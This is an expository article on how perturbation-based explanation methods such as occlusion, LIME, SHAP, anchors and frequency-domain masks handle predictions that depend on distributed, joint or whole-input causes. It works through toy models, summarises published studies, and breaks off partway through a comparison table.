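# How reliable perturbation-based explanations are when a prediction depends on the whole input

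## How perturbation-based explanations work, and what a non-local cause is

Perturbation-based explanations identify which parts of an input seem to have mattered to a single prediction of a machine-learning model. A program alters parts of the input and measures how the output changes. The best-known methods are occlusion, LIME, SHAP and anchors. People apply them to classifiers of photographs, text, medical records and loan applications, and much of their appeal is that they need only the model's outputs.

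A classifier learns from examples to take an input, such as a photograph or a patient's data, and return a probability for each of several labels. A large one contains millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them why a photograph got its label, so it is called a "black box". Accuracy figures don't explain a particular prediction either, because they describe a model's record over many inputs, while a patient or a loan applicant has only one. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, gives the example of a model that predicts flu. The doctor gets a short list of reasons with the prediction, in which sneezing and headache count for flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it. She can then check the list against her medical knowledge. Legislators have begun to want something similar. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only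 Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) cites Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act as an existing legal right to an explanation.

Perturbation-based explanations are post-hoc, because they are produced after training, and model-agnostic, because they use only the model's inputs and outputs. They are also local, because each one explains a single prediction rather than the model's behaviour in general.

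### The four steps

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found that 26 published methods all work by simulating the removal of parts of the input. They trace the idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which tests whether an effect disappears when something is taken away. Their framework has three choices: how to remove the parts, which output to observe, and how to summarise the results. Adding the choice of parts as a first step gives a four-step procedure.

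1. Divide the input into units. A unit is a part that the explanation will score: a word, a table column, a time step, or a "superpixel", which is a contiguous patch of similar pixels. The units need not be what the model itself works with. An image network reads three colour values for every pixel, while the explanation of its output may have only a few dozen patches.
2. Remove some units. A mask is a list of zeros and ones that says which units an altered copy of the input keeps and which it loses. Most models can't take an input with holes in it, so something has to fill the gap, and that filler is the baseline: grey pixels, an average, or values drawn from other data.
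3. Record the output. The value function $v(S)$ is the model's output for a copy that keeps only the units in the set $S$. If $N$ is the set of all units, $v(N)$ is the ordinary prediction and $v(\varnothing)$ is the output when everything is baseline.
4. Turn the records into scores or a rule. With $d$ units there are $2^d$ possible sets, about a thousand for ten units and a million for twenty. Nobody can read a table that long. The usual summary is an attribution, one score per unit, presented as that unit's contribution to the prediction.

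The table of $v(S)$ contains all the information about the model that any of these methods can use. The methods differ in which rows they look up and how they summarize them.

### Four rules for the last step

Occlusion removes one unit at a time and takes the drop in output as that unit's score:

$$\phi_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used occlusion by sliding a grey square across photographs. For a photograph of a small dog with a ball, the network's top label stayed "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but changed to "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face and left the ball in view. Occlusion takes little compute because it needs only one altered copy of the input per unit, but it doesn't measure the effect of removing two units together.

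LIME (short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) looks at many random masks and fits a simple model, the surrogate, to the outputs. The surrogate is usually linear, so it has one weight per unit, and those weights are the scores. Formally the explanation is

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\ \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 .$$

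Here $f$ is the black box, $z'$ is a mask, $z$ is the altered copy made from it, and $g(z')$ is the surrogate's estimate of the output. The factor $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$ gives more weight to copies close to the original input $x$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ is a width set by the user. The penalty $\Omega(g)$ keeps the surrogate short. Ribeiro and colleagues implemented it as a cap of $K$ units, using one regression to pick the units and a second to set their weights. With 5,000 altered copies, explaining one prediction of a forest of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction by Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.

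SHAP gets its scores from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley showed in 1953 how to divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the units as players and the output as the payoff:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

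The fraction looks forbidding but its meaning is plain. Start from an input that is baseline throughout, restore the units one at a time in random order, and note how far the output moves when unit $i$ comes in. The score is the average of that movement over all possible orders. It follows that the scores always add up to the whole distance travelled:

$$\sum_{i} \phi_i = v(N) - v(\varnothing) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

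The second equality holds when the baseline values are drawn from the data, so that $v(\varnothing)$ is the model's average output. *The Explanation Game* (2019) mentions the other common option, which is to set $v(\varnothing)$ to the output for a chosen neutral input, such as an empty string for a text classifier.

Why this formula and not another? Lundberg and Lee proved that it is the only way of giving one additive score per unit that has three properties: the scores account for the full output, a missing unit scores zero, and a unit's score never falls when the model changes so as to depend on that unit at least as much in every combination. The proof takes $v$ as given. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, stress that the choice of $v$ stays open and is often the most consequential one an analyst makes. As for cost, the exact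 sum runs over every subset, which is generally out of reach beyond about twenty units, so in practice programs sample. One popular shortcut, Kernel SHAP, is LIME's weighted regression with the penalty dropped and the closeness weights swapped for

$$\pi(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)} .$$

With those weights and all the masks, the regression returns exactly the Shapley values. LIME and SHAP are therefore closely related, and both describe the black box by a sum of one number per unit.

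Anchors do without scores. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, look for a rule $A$, a few conditions on the input, such that the prediction nearly always stays the same as long as the conditions hold, whatever happens to the rest. Two numbers describe a rule. Its precision is the share of altered copies satisfying the rule that get the original label, and its coverage is the share of all altered copies that satisfy the rule in the first place:

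$$\mathrm{prec}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\cdot \mid A)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(z) = f(x)\}\big], \qquad \mathrm{cov}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[A(z)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution from which the program draws the copies. The aim is the widest coverage among rules whose precision reaches a threshold, 0.95 in the paper. The basic search starts from an empty rule and adds whichever condition raises precision most, until the rule passes. For a model that sorted loans, one resulting rule read: if the applicant's FICO score (an American credit rating) is 649 or lower, predict a bad loan. An anchor, in other words, names a sufficient set, meaning units that preserve the prediction when the rest of the input changes.

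### An example where all four agree

Take a toy bank model that adds up three columns. With income and debt in tens of thousands, its formula is

$$f = 20 + 3 \times \text{income} - 2 \times \text{debt} + \text{years in job},$$

and the bank approves any application that scores 35 or more. The average applicant earns 40,000, owes 50,000 and has been six years in the job, which makes a score of 28. One particular applicant earns 70,000, owes 20,000 and has four years in the job. Her score is 41 and she gets the loan. Why?

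The units are the three columns, and the baseline for each is the average applicant's value. Three units give eight sets:

| Columns kept at her own values | $v(S)$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| none | 28 | refuse |
| income | 37 | approve |
| debt | 34 | refuse |
| years | 26 | refuse |
| income, debt | 43 | approve |
| income, years | 35 | approve |
| debt, years | 32 | refuse |
| all three | 41 | approve |

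Occlusion compares the last row with the three rows above it. The score is 32 without her income, so income gets $41 - 32 = 9$. Debt gets $41 - 35 = 6$. Years get $41 - 43 = -2$, which means her short time in the job lowered her score by two points.

With no cap on the number of units, LIME finds the surrogate $28 + 9z_1 + 6z_2 - 2z_3$, where each $z$ is 1 if the copy keeps that column and 0 if not. This surrogate matches all eight rows exactly, so the row weights don't affect the result.

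For SHAP, restoring income first moves the score from 28 to 37. Restoring it after debt moves the score from 34 to 43, after years from 26 to 35, and last of all from 32 to 41. Every order gives 9, so the average is 9. The effects of the other two columns don't depend on the order either, and the three SHAP scores add up to $9 + 6 - 2 = 13$, which is her score of 41 minus the average of 28. Lundberg and Lee's shortcut for linear models with independent inputs, which multiplies a column's weight by its distance from the average, gives the same numbers. For debt, it gives $-2 \times (2 - 5) = 6$.

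The anchor explains the decision, not the score. If the eight rows are equally likely, the empty rule has a precision of one half, because four of them end in approval. Fixing her debt or her years leaves precision at one half. Fixing her income raises it to 1, so the search stops with the rule "income is 70,000", which has a coverage of one half.

These explanations are good because the applicant can use the three scores to work out what the model would have done in all eight cases, including those that change two columns at once. This works because the model is a sum with one term per column. Günther and colleagues note that the known guarantees are for models of this kind: SHAP recovers the coefficients of linear and additive models, and LIME recovers those of linear models. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) write in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*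 that no single additive explanation can perfectly describe a model if any part of it is not a sum of separate terms, and that methods differ in how they distribute the remainder.

### Three kinds of non-local cause

The pomeranian's face is a local cause because it sits in one small part of the picture and the label depends entirely on it. A non-local cause is anything that drives a prediction without lying in one small part of the input, and there are three kinds.

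Distributed evidence is evidence present in many parts of the input, often so that several of them would each suffice. For example, if a film review contains the words "superb", "moving" and "unforgettable", removing any one of them leaves the review plainly favourable, and a sensible classifier will still label it that way. In the notation above, $v(\{i\})$ is close to $v(N)$ for several different units $i$. Distributed evidence is common in photographs too. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), which summarises several years of work at Oregon State University, reports that for a significant number of images the network could reach a confident prediction in several different ways.

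A joint cause is a combination of parts, or a relation between them, that matters although each part alone does not. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020), which introduced a test set for detecting abusive images with captions, gives the example of the caption "love the way you smell today" on a picture of a skunk. The caption and the picture are each harmless, but together they make an insult. The organisers also collected alternative pictures and captions that turn a hateful meme harmless, so that a model can't rely on the words or the picture alone. According to *Classification of Multimodal Hate Speech* (2020), a report on the winning entry, 40 per cent of the development and test memes were hateful only through the combination, while 10 per cent were hateful through one part by itself. The simplest mathematical case is a product, $f = x_1 x_2$, with both inputs equal to 1 and a baseline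 of 0. Changing only one input from 0 to 1 leaves the output at 0, while changing both raises it to 1, and Shapley's formula assigns half of that increase to each input.

A whole-input property is a quantity computed over the entire input: average brightness, dominant frequency, overall shape, a count. The everyday example is an old-looking photograph. Ribeiro and colleagues raised it themselves in the paper that launched LIME, where they conceded that if a model labels sepia-toned images "retro", the presence or absence of superpixels cannot explain it. The brown tint belongs to the picture as a whole. Google researchers made a similar complaint about heatmaps (images that colour each region by its score) in *Explaining in Style* (2021): such maps do poorly with attributes like size and colour that have no particular place. *Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) shows what that looks like in practice.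 There, the normal examples were red digits and the digit one, and the oddities were other digits in other colours. The heatmaps marked the bar of a seven and the loop of a nine. Nothing in them revealed that the colour was wrong as well. (The maps came from a network built to produce them, not from masks, so the case illustrates the trouble with maps of places in general more than any fault of LIME or SHAP.)

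Whether a case involves distributed evidence or a whole-input property depends on what the model computes, so you can't tell from the picture alone. For example, every patch of a sepia photograph is brown. A model that needs only a few brown patches, no matter which, uses distributed evidence, while a model that compares the average colour of the whole frame with a threshold uses a whole-input property. The two models could give the same label to every photograph in a collection and still respond quite differently to masks.

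### A local explanation is not a local cause

The word "local" has two meanings in this literature, and they are easy to confuse. In LIME's name, it refers to the neighbourhood of one input among all possible inputs. The surrogate need only be accurate for copies that resemble the photograph being explained, and may be very inaccurate for other images. "Local" can also describe a cause confined to one part of the photograph. An explanation can be local in the first sense even if the reason for the prediction is the tint of the entire frame.

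A global explanation can also involve a local cause. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. "This model relies on the ID column for all its patients" would be a global explanation because it covers every patient, but the cause would be local because it is a single column.

The belief that causes occupy small regions is a separate assumption. The Oregon State team calls it the locality assumption, meaning that the network classifies an image without involving all of its pixels. For a while the team graded its own explanations by locality, giving a higher score to a feature that touched fewer parts of a bird. Reviewers criticized this measure more than any of the team's others. They asked whether the assumption was true, and why the average feature covered about seven of the fifteen annotated parts. The team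 replied partly that six of the fifteen are crowded onto the bird's head, where a blurry heatmap easily spills from one to the next. That is a fair point about the measurement, but it doesn't settle whether the assumption is true. For photographs in general, this has to be checked on the model at hand, because the procedure of masking and scoring doesn't guarantee it.

### Three senses of "reliable"

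People use "reliable" in three senses when they describe explanations. An explanation can be reliable in one sense but not in another, so from here on we specify which sense we mean in each judgment.

An explanation is reliable about the model if its scores predict what the model does. The usual measure is fidelity, which is how well the explanation predicts the model's outputs on altered inputs. The toy bank's scores have perfect fidelity. Most people who build these methods have this kind of reliability in mind. *Explaining in Style*, for example, states that its goal is to explain what the classifier is learning rather than the true label.

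An explanation is reliable about the label if the parts with high scores are truly linked to what the label stands for. A doctor needs this kind of reliability to read "headache" as a sign of flu, and not merely as something the model responds to. In LIME's best-known demonstration, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it was right on 94 per cent of held-out messages. LIME gave high scores to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class, an accident of how the dataset was put together. The explanation was right about the model, and very useful for that reason, but it would have misled anyone who took it as a description of how atheists write. Sarpong and Commey warn against a related mistake, which is to read a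 score as a causal effect. Most attribution methods measure associations relative to some reference data, and these are causal only under assumptions that papers rarely state.

Finally, an explanation is reliable for the reader if it leads them to true conclusions. High fidelity does not guarantee this. Günther and colleagues give the extreme case of an "explanation" that repeats the model's output, which is entirely faithful but teaches the reader nothing. More often, the reader learns something and then overgeneralizes it. In an example from the anchors paper, LIME explains why a model called one sentence positive and gives the word "not" a positive score. The score is accurate for that sentence, but a reader who applies it to the next sentence will wrongly expect "not" to count as positive there too. The anchor for such a sentence is the pair "not" and "bad", which keeps the joint cause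 together and shows when the rule applies.

Checking for this sense requires testing people. In forward simulation, people see explanations and then predict the model's output on new inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues score such a test by human precision, the share of a person's confident predictions that are correct. Asking people whether they trust the model can't replace this test, because in many of the Oregon State team's own user studies, simple heatmaps raised people's trust in the network but did not improve their predictions of its output, and sometimes made them worse.

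## Dividing the input: causes that no region, word or moment contains

Perturbation methods need the input divided into units before the first query to the model, and the software usually does this by default. It divides images into superpixels or squares, text into words or fragments of words, and time series, such as heart traces or sound recordings, into single time steps or short windows. Tables are already divided into columns.

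Tables are the easy case, because a column usually means something. A bank's model could plausibly use income, whereas the 37th superpixel of an image is only a region where something useful might appear. But a tabular model can also depend on something that has no column, such as how many fields the applicant left blank.

Dividing the input into $d$ parts limits the explanation, because all four methods use only the model's outputs on the $2^d$ altered copies. If a sepia photograph is cut into patches and the baseline is grey, each patch in a copy is either grey or full-strength sepia. No copy shows the whole photograph at half the tint, so two models that respond quite differently to a fading tint can get identical scores.

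The way the input is divided also determines the form of the explanation, which for the photograph is a list of patches and their contributions. If the prediction depends on the tint of the whole frame, the closest such list gives every patch an equal, small contribution. The reader can't infer the tint from this list, because a model that responds to brightness, graininess or blur could produce the same one.

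Resizing the patches doesn't help when no region contains the cause of a prediction. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023) remark in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* that occlusion is useful when a prediction rests on discrete features smaller than the hidden area. If the hidden area covers the whole picture, the only score is $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, the difference between the output for the full picture and the output with everything hidden. Explanations that score sets of patches, discussed later, still identify regions.

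### The mean of sixteen patches

Consider a model that takes a grey image of 16 patches, with brightness running from 0 for black to 1 for white, and outputs the mean:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16} x_i .$$

With a baseline of 0.5, occlusion, SHAP and LIME (with no cap on the number of units) all give the same scores because $f$ is a plain sum: $\phi_i = (x_i - 0.5)/16$.

For an image with an even brightness of 0.6, the model outputs 0.6, which is 0.1 above the baseline, and each of the 16 patches gets a score of 0.00625. These equal scores describe the model about as well as a list of patches can.

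Raising one patch to 0.9 increases the output to 0.61875 and gives that patch a score of 0.025, four times that of any other. The other fifteen patches together contribute 0.09375 of the total score of 0.11875, or 79 per cent, but only the bright patch stands out on a heatmap, so nearly anyone would take it for the reason the output is high. If the model labels an image "bright" whenever the output reaches 0.55, that patch is neither necessary nor sufficient for the label. The image keeps the label when the bright patch is set to baseline, because the output is still 0.594, but loses it when only the bright patch is kept, because the output falls to 0.525.

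These scores are all correct and predict the output exactly for all 65,536 masks, so the explanation is as reliable about the model as it can be. It is still unreliable for readers, who take the patch with the largest score to be the reason for the output even though no patch contains that reason.

Short explanations make the mistake easier. If the user limits LIME to one unit, the surrogate keeps the bright patch and drops the rest. Anchors do much the same. Suppose the program keeps or replaces each patch with equal probability. The empty rule then has a precision of 0.74, and fixing the bright patch raises it to 0.98. That exceeds the usual threshold of 0.95, so the search stops and returns that patch as the whole explanation. The rule is valid by the method's definition, because about half of the other patches normally remain in each copy, and together with the bright patch they are nearly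 always enough to produce the same prediction. The prediction changes when only the bright patch is kept, so a reader would be wrong to conclude that it is enough by itself.

Displaying the scores adds another distortion. A score like 0.00625 is too small to show as a colour, so plotting programs rescale the scores, commonly by dividing each one by the largest or by stretching the range so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1.

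| Image | Patch | Score | Divided by the largest | Stretched to 0–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even, 0.6 | each of 16 | 0.00625 | 1 | undefined |
| One patch at 0.9 | the bright one | 0.025 | 1 | 1 |
| One patch at 0.9 | each of the other 15 | 0.00625 | 0.25 | 0 |

Dividing by the largest score colours the even image solid red. It would do the same at a brightness of 0.51 or 0.99, so the reader cannot see how large the effect was. Stretching is worse because it blanks out the fifteen patches that supply 79 per cent of the effect in the second image, and it would divide zero by zero on the even image if the scores were exactly equal. The scores of a real network usually come from random masks and differ slightly by chance, and stretching turns this sampling noise into a crisp pattern of red and blank patches.

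The same image can also be divided into two different units, its overall level and its pattern (how far each patch departs from that level). Shifting the whole image until its mean is 0.5 removes the level, and setting every patch to the image's mean removes the pattern. The output is now 0.61875 when the copy keeps the level and 0.5 when it doesn't, regardless of the pattern. Occlusion and SHAP therefore both give 0.11875 to the level and 0 to the pattern. With the same model and formulas, both methods now give the right answer, but only because whoever chose the units already suspected brightness. Experiments described later found that people often overlook brightness and contrast.

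### Heatmaps that mark the place and miss the property

The mean-brightness model is a worst case because its cause has no location. A property with a specific location can also be invisible on a heatmap. Cohen and colleagues give an example from face classifiers that share a network and differ only in the weights of the last layer. One detects a "pointy nose" and another a "big nose", but both heatmaps highlight the nose, and nobody could tell from them which classifier was which. The heatmaps came from three methods that use the network's gradients (how fast the output changes with each pixel), so the example didn't test masks. Masks would have the same problem, though, because hiding the nose removes both its pointiness and its size.

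The "pointy nose" and "big nose" classifiers respond in nearly opposite ways. Cohen and colleagues altered each face until the "pointy nose" output dropped, aiming for a fall of 0.6, and then ran the altered face through the other classifiers. For every point that "pointy nose" fell, "big nose" rose by 0.86 on average. "Smiling" tended to fall along with "pointy nose", which a heatmap centred on the nose does not show. The "smiling" and "pointy nose" labels were only weakly related in the training data.

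*Explaining in Style* describes a similar case, a classifier that separates lions from cheetahs partly by eye size. A reader would want to know that making the eyes bigger changes the output, but a heatmap can only show which area to change.

Time series are also hard for people to read. Rezaei and Liu (2024), in *Explanation Space*, point out that a feature such as the dominant frequency is hard to show along a time axis in a way users can understand. A steady hum, for example, is present throughout a recording, so a map of important moments can't single it out. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020) found another problem in series that track several measurements at once. On one synthetic dataset, the explanation methods identified the right time steps but not the informative measurements within them, although the models classified more than 95 per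 cent of cases correctly.

In *What about the Latent Space?* (2023), Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi tested LIME, Kernel SHAP and two gradient methods on series generated as sums of sine waves. In four of the ten tasks, the label depended on a shapelet, a short distinctive stretch of the curve. In the other six, it depended on the frequency, phase or amplitude of the dominant wave, with two tasks for each. Most of the classifiers learned these well, and a convolutional network reached 96 per cent on frequency. But when the label depended on a property of the wave, the methods didn't produce maps that a person could interpret. The same group's workshop paper, *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series*, calls the failure systematic. The journal version adds recordings from a real dataset on machine maintenance, and its list of methods that might be worth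 refining for such causes doesn't include LIME or Kernel SHAP.

Schröder and colleagues also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that if the maps highlight one specific segment, the cause is probably a local shape, and if the maps make no sense, the user should try another kind of explanation. The second suggestion is good advice, but the first is risky because the map for the sixteen-patch model highlights a single patch even though the cause is spread over the whole image.

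### Masking frequencies instead of moments

Signals come with a ready-made alternative to time steps. The Fourier transform rewrites a series as a sum of sine waves, with one coefficient for each frequency, and the inverse transform turns the coefficients back into the series. The hum that filled every moment of the recording now occupies one coefficient. Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024), in *FreqRISE*, use this to move the mask:

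1. Transform the series into its frequency coefficients.
2. Keep each coefficient with probability one half and set the rest to zero.
3. Transform the result back into an ordinary series and run the model on it.
4. Repeat with $N$ random masks, and score each frequency by the model's average output over the masks that kept it.

In symbols, with $g$ for the transform and $M_n(k)$ equal to 1 if mask $n$ keeps frequency $k$,

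$$R(k) = \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]} \sum_{n=1}^{N} f\big(g^{-1}(g(x)\odot M_n)\big)\, M_n(k).$$

The model doesn't change and still takes waveforms, so the method needs only inputs and outputs. The scoring rule comes from RISE, an earlier method that masks pixels. An irrelevant frequency gets a middling score instead of zero, because $R(k)$ is an average output and not a difference between outputs.

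The first test used synthetic series of 2,560 steps, each a sum of sine waves. The class depended on which of four frequencies (5, 16, 32 and 53) were present, giving 16 classes, and the classifier made no errors. With 3,000 masks per explanation, FreqRISE always gave the true frequencies the highest scores. Two gradient-based methods, adapted to give frequency scores, scored 99 per cent on this measure for a model trained with little noise. For a model trained with a lot of noise, they dropped to 52 and 64 per cent, while FreqRISE stayed at 100.

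Those maps are cluttered because no score in them is zero, so Brüsch and colleagues also tried a version that blanks every score below the 99.7th percentile. A series of 2,560 steps has 1,281 distinct frequencies, so the cutoff leaves about four, and at most four matter in this dataset. The clean picture is therefore partly due to a threshold that happens to match the number of frequencies that matter, and someone with a real recording wouldn't know where to set it.

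The second test used AudioMNIST, a collection of 30,000 recordings of spoken digits by 60 people. One network recognised the digit with 96.9 per cent accuracy, and another the speaker's gender with 98.6 per cent. To grade an explanation, Brüsch and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring parts in steps, from 5 to 50 per cent, and measured the area under the curve of the model's probability for the true class. A low area means that the probability collapsed early. For digits the area was 0.207 when the units were moments, 0.119 when they were frequencies, and 0.076 when they were small cells of time and frequency together. That order makes sense, because a spoken digit consists of certain pitches in a certain sequence. For gender the three figures were 0.266, 0.226 and 0.230. Here the finer cells were no improvement, and both gradient methods did better with them than FreqRISE did. The pitch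 of the voice is enough to tell most men from most women, so adding a time axis only multiplies the units. (Deleting a tenth of the moments and deleting a tenth of the frequencies damage a recording in different ways, which makes comparisons across domains rough.)

The method takes a lot of computing time, because each AudioMNIST explanation required running the model on one recording with 10,000 masks, once per mask. With fewer masks, the relevant frequencies still emerged, but the irrelevant ones were harder to rule out.

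Setting single frequencies to zero also has side effects. Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024), in *FLEXtime*, demonstrate them on a man saying "one". When they kept only the coefficients between 124 and 130 hertz, the rebuilt signal acquired oscillations that the original didn't have, mostly in the first 2,800 of its 8,000 samples. FLEXtime avoids this by making the units wider. A bank of filters splits the signal into bands, 128 of them for the digit task, and the program looks for a set of band weights $m_l$ between 0 and 1 that preserves the prediction while letting little of the signal through. It minimises

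$$\mathcal{L}_D(\hat y, \hat y^M) + \lambda \max\!\Big(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} m_l - r,\ 0\Big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_D$ measures how far the prediction on the filtered signal departs from the original one, $L$ is the number of bands, and $r$ is the share of the signal that may pass without penalty. The search uses the model's gradients, so FLEXtime isn't model-agnostic.

Given only the top tenth of the frequencies, the digit network assigned the true class an average probability of 0.907 when FLEXtime chose them and 0.858 when FreqRISE did. For a network that identifies sleep stages from brain waves, the figures were 0.746 and 0.638, and on gender the two methods tied. Brüsch and colleagues had tuned the filters to maximise this same measure on other recordings, which gives FLEXtime some advantage. The sleep maps are also encouraging because the scores for the stage known as N2 peaked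 near 13 hertz, and specialists recognise that stage partly by bursts of 12 to 14 hertz called sleep spindles. A reader who knows about spindles can interpret that peak, whereas a map of which moments mattered would have left them to spot the rhythm themselves.

The most recent method, XACT, extends FLEXtime's learned masks to time and frequency at once (Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues, 2026, *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers*). It works with any linear transform that can be undone, including wavelets, which use short windows for high frequencies and long ones for low frequencies. Two further penalties keep the mask smooth and steer it away from regions where the signal has almost no energy. In the test data, which imitated telephone keypad tones, two frequencies sounded together in one of ten time slots, with up to four distracting tones elsewhere. On average,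 97 per cent of the time-frequency cells that XACT ranked in its top two were correct, compared with 93 per cent for FreqRISE and 84 per cent for a gradient-based method.

On real recordings, no method was best on every measure. XACT's maps were much more compact, but FreqRISE did better when Frehr and colleagues added parts of the signal back in order of score and measured how the probability of the true class recovered. With FreqRISE, that probability averaged 0.95 on the sleep data, which is suspiciously high because the network labels only 80 per cent of recordings correctly. The selected cells must have led the network to the right stage for some recordings that it gets wrong when it has the whole signal. A mask can evidently find parts that push the output towards a class without showing how the network handled the full recording.

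All three methods assume that the cause is compact in the chosen domain. Brüsch and colleagues say that no existing method can identify the right domain, and they leave the choice to experts. For speech and brain waves, researchers have settled on frequency after a century of work. Experts have no such tradition to draw on for a new kind of sensor. A cause like a slow upward trend or the number of peaks would be as scattered across frequencies as the hum was across moments.

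### Changing one attribute at a time

For photographs there is no standard transform with a coefficient for pupil size or an open mouth. The method introduced in *Explaining in Style*, StylEx, learns one from images. It relies on a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce realistic images by competing with a second network that tries to tell them from real ones. The generator builds each image from a list of numbers, or coordinates, and in the type that StylEx uses, many coordinates control one visible attribute each. The procedure runs as follows:

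1. Train the generator together with an encoder that converts a real photograph into coordinates. The training penalises any reconstruction to which the classifier gives a different output from the original.
2. Shift each coordinate up and down on a set of images, and record the average change in the classifier's output.
3. Keep the coordinate with the largest effect, set aside the images on which it has a large effect by itself, and repeat with the remaining images.
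4. For one particular photograph, rank the kept coordinates by their effect on it, and show the picture before and after each change.

The result is a statement about a property, for example that larger pupils would lower the probability of "cat". When no single change has much effect, the program can add changes one at a time until the label flips.

Whether this works depends on the generator. The researchers tried to flip the labels of 1,000 images by changing at most ten attributes. They succeeded on 100 per cent of retina scans, 91 per cent of leaves and 25 per cent of cats and dogs, though the last figure rises to 94 per cent with 40 attributes. When they left the classifier out of the generator's training, success fell to 58 per cent on leaves and zero on retinas. The generator had learned to draw only healthy eyes, so it had no coordinate for the signs of disease the classifier used.

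StylEx's user study tested whether people could recognise the attributes. Participants watched two animations of one attribute changing, then chose which of two further animations showed the same attribute. They were right 93 per cent of the time for cats and dogs and 98 per cent for perceived age, compared with 65 and 85 per cent for coordinates that an earlier method picked. When asked to describe the age classifier's top attribute in a few words, all of them mentioned glasses. Participants could clearly see what changed, but they were not asked to predict the classifier's output on a new photograph, so the study doesn't establish that the explanations are reliable for the reader.

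StylEx requires a new generator for each classifier, and a person has to inspect and name every coordinate. DiffEx, the method introduced in *Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2024), replaces both the custom generator and the human labeller with off-the-shelf models. A vision-language model, which takes images and text together, generates a branching list of attributes from sample images, such as "beard" with "goatee" and "Balbo beard" beneath it. A text-driven image editor then applies attributes to the samples, and the program averages the classifier's outputs for each one. It explores the sub-types of only the most influential branches, so it doesn't have to test the whole list. DiffEx needs only the classifier's outputs, so it is model-agnostic, like LIME. It also works on whole scenes. Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag found, for example, that adding a collar to an animal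 makes one classifier much more likely to call it a dog.

Kazimi and colleagues showed 35 people a picture of a bird before and after an edit and asked them to choose, from four options, the attribute that best explained the change. They chose correctly 53 per cent of the time with a heatmap, 76.5 per cent with StylEx and 88 per cent with DiffEx. The comparison is uneven because the DiffEx group also saw the name of the attribute, so it mostly shows that a caption helps people name a change. With a heatmap, people did fairly well on the colour of the upper plumage (76 per cent) but badly on feather texture (35 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing).

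Both methods work only if the generator can draw the attribute that matters, and DiffEx also needs the language model to have listed it. Both also rely on each edit changing only one thing. When 50 other participants rated DiffEx's edits for this on a scale of one to five, the average was about 3.2, so part of a measured effect may come from something else the edit changed. A map of patches for the sepia photograph at least looks suspiciously even, but if tint is missing from a list of attributes, the program ranks the others and the reader gets a plausible answer with no sign that anything is absent.

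## Removing parts: spare evidence and the damage done by masks

If removing a unit leaves the output unchanged, the unit may have been irrelevant, or the rest of the input may contain a substitute for it. If the output changes, the unit may have mattered, or the model may have reacted to the baseline that replaced it. In either case, a single masked copy isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, even when the units are well chosen.

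### When either of two patches is enough

Take a photograph with a school bus in patch A and another in patch B. A classifier gives "school bus" an output of 1 if at least one of the two patches is visible, and 0 otherwise:

$$v(\varnothing) = 0, \qquad v(\{A\}) = v(\{B\}) = v(\{A,B\}) = 1.$$

When occlusion hides A, the output is still 1, so A scores $1 - 1 = 0$. B scores 0 for the same reason, even though the output depends only on these two patches.

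Real networks behave this way too. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* found that in certain photographs, including one of a school bus, a small patch was enough for a confident classification, but removing it didn't lower the network's confidence.

Hiding patches in pairs would reveal that the buses matter here, but not in a photograph with three buses. If any one of $k$ units is enough, hiding fewer than $k$ of them leaves the output unchanged. An image of 16 patches has 120 pairs and 560 triples, so the number of combinations to test soon becomes large. SHAP splits the output equally between the two buses instead of giving them zeros, but equal scores are also ambiguous.

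Explanations that name sets of units can express more. Kelly and Chockler (2025) define three kinds in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*. They draw on the theory of actual causality, which is about what it means for one particular event to have caused another. A sufficient explanation is a minimal set of pixels that keeps the original label when the mask hides everything else. A necessary explanation is a minimal set whose removal changes the label when everything else stays. A complete explanation is a minimal set that meets both conditions. "Minimal" means that no smaller part of the set would do, so one prediction can have several explanations of each kind, and they can differ in size.

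The table applies these definitions to the bus classifier and to another one that outputs 1 only when both patches are visible.

| | Either patch is enough | Both patches are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion scores for A and B | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
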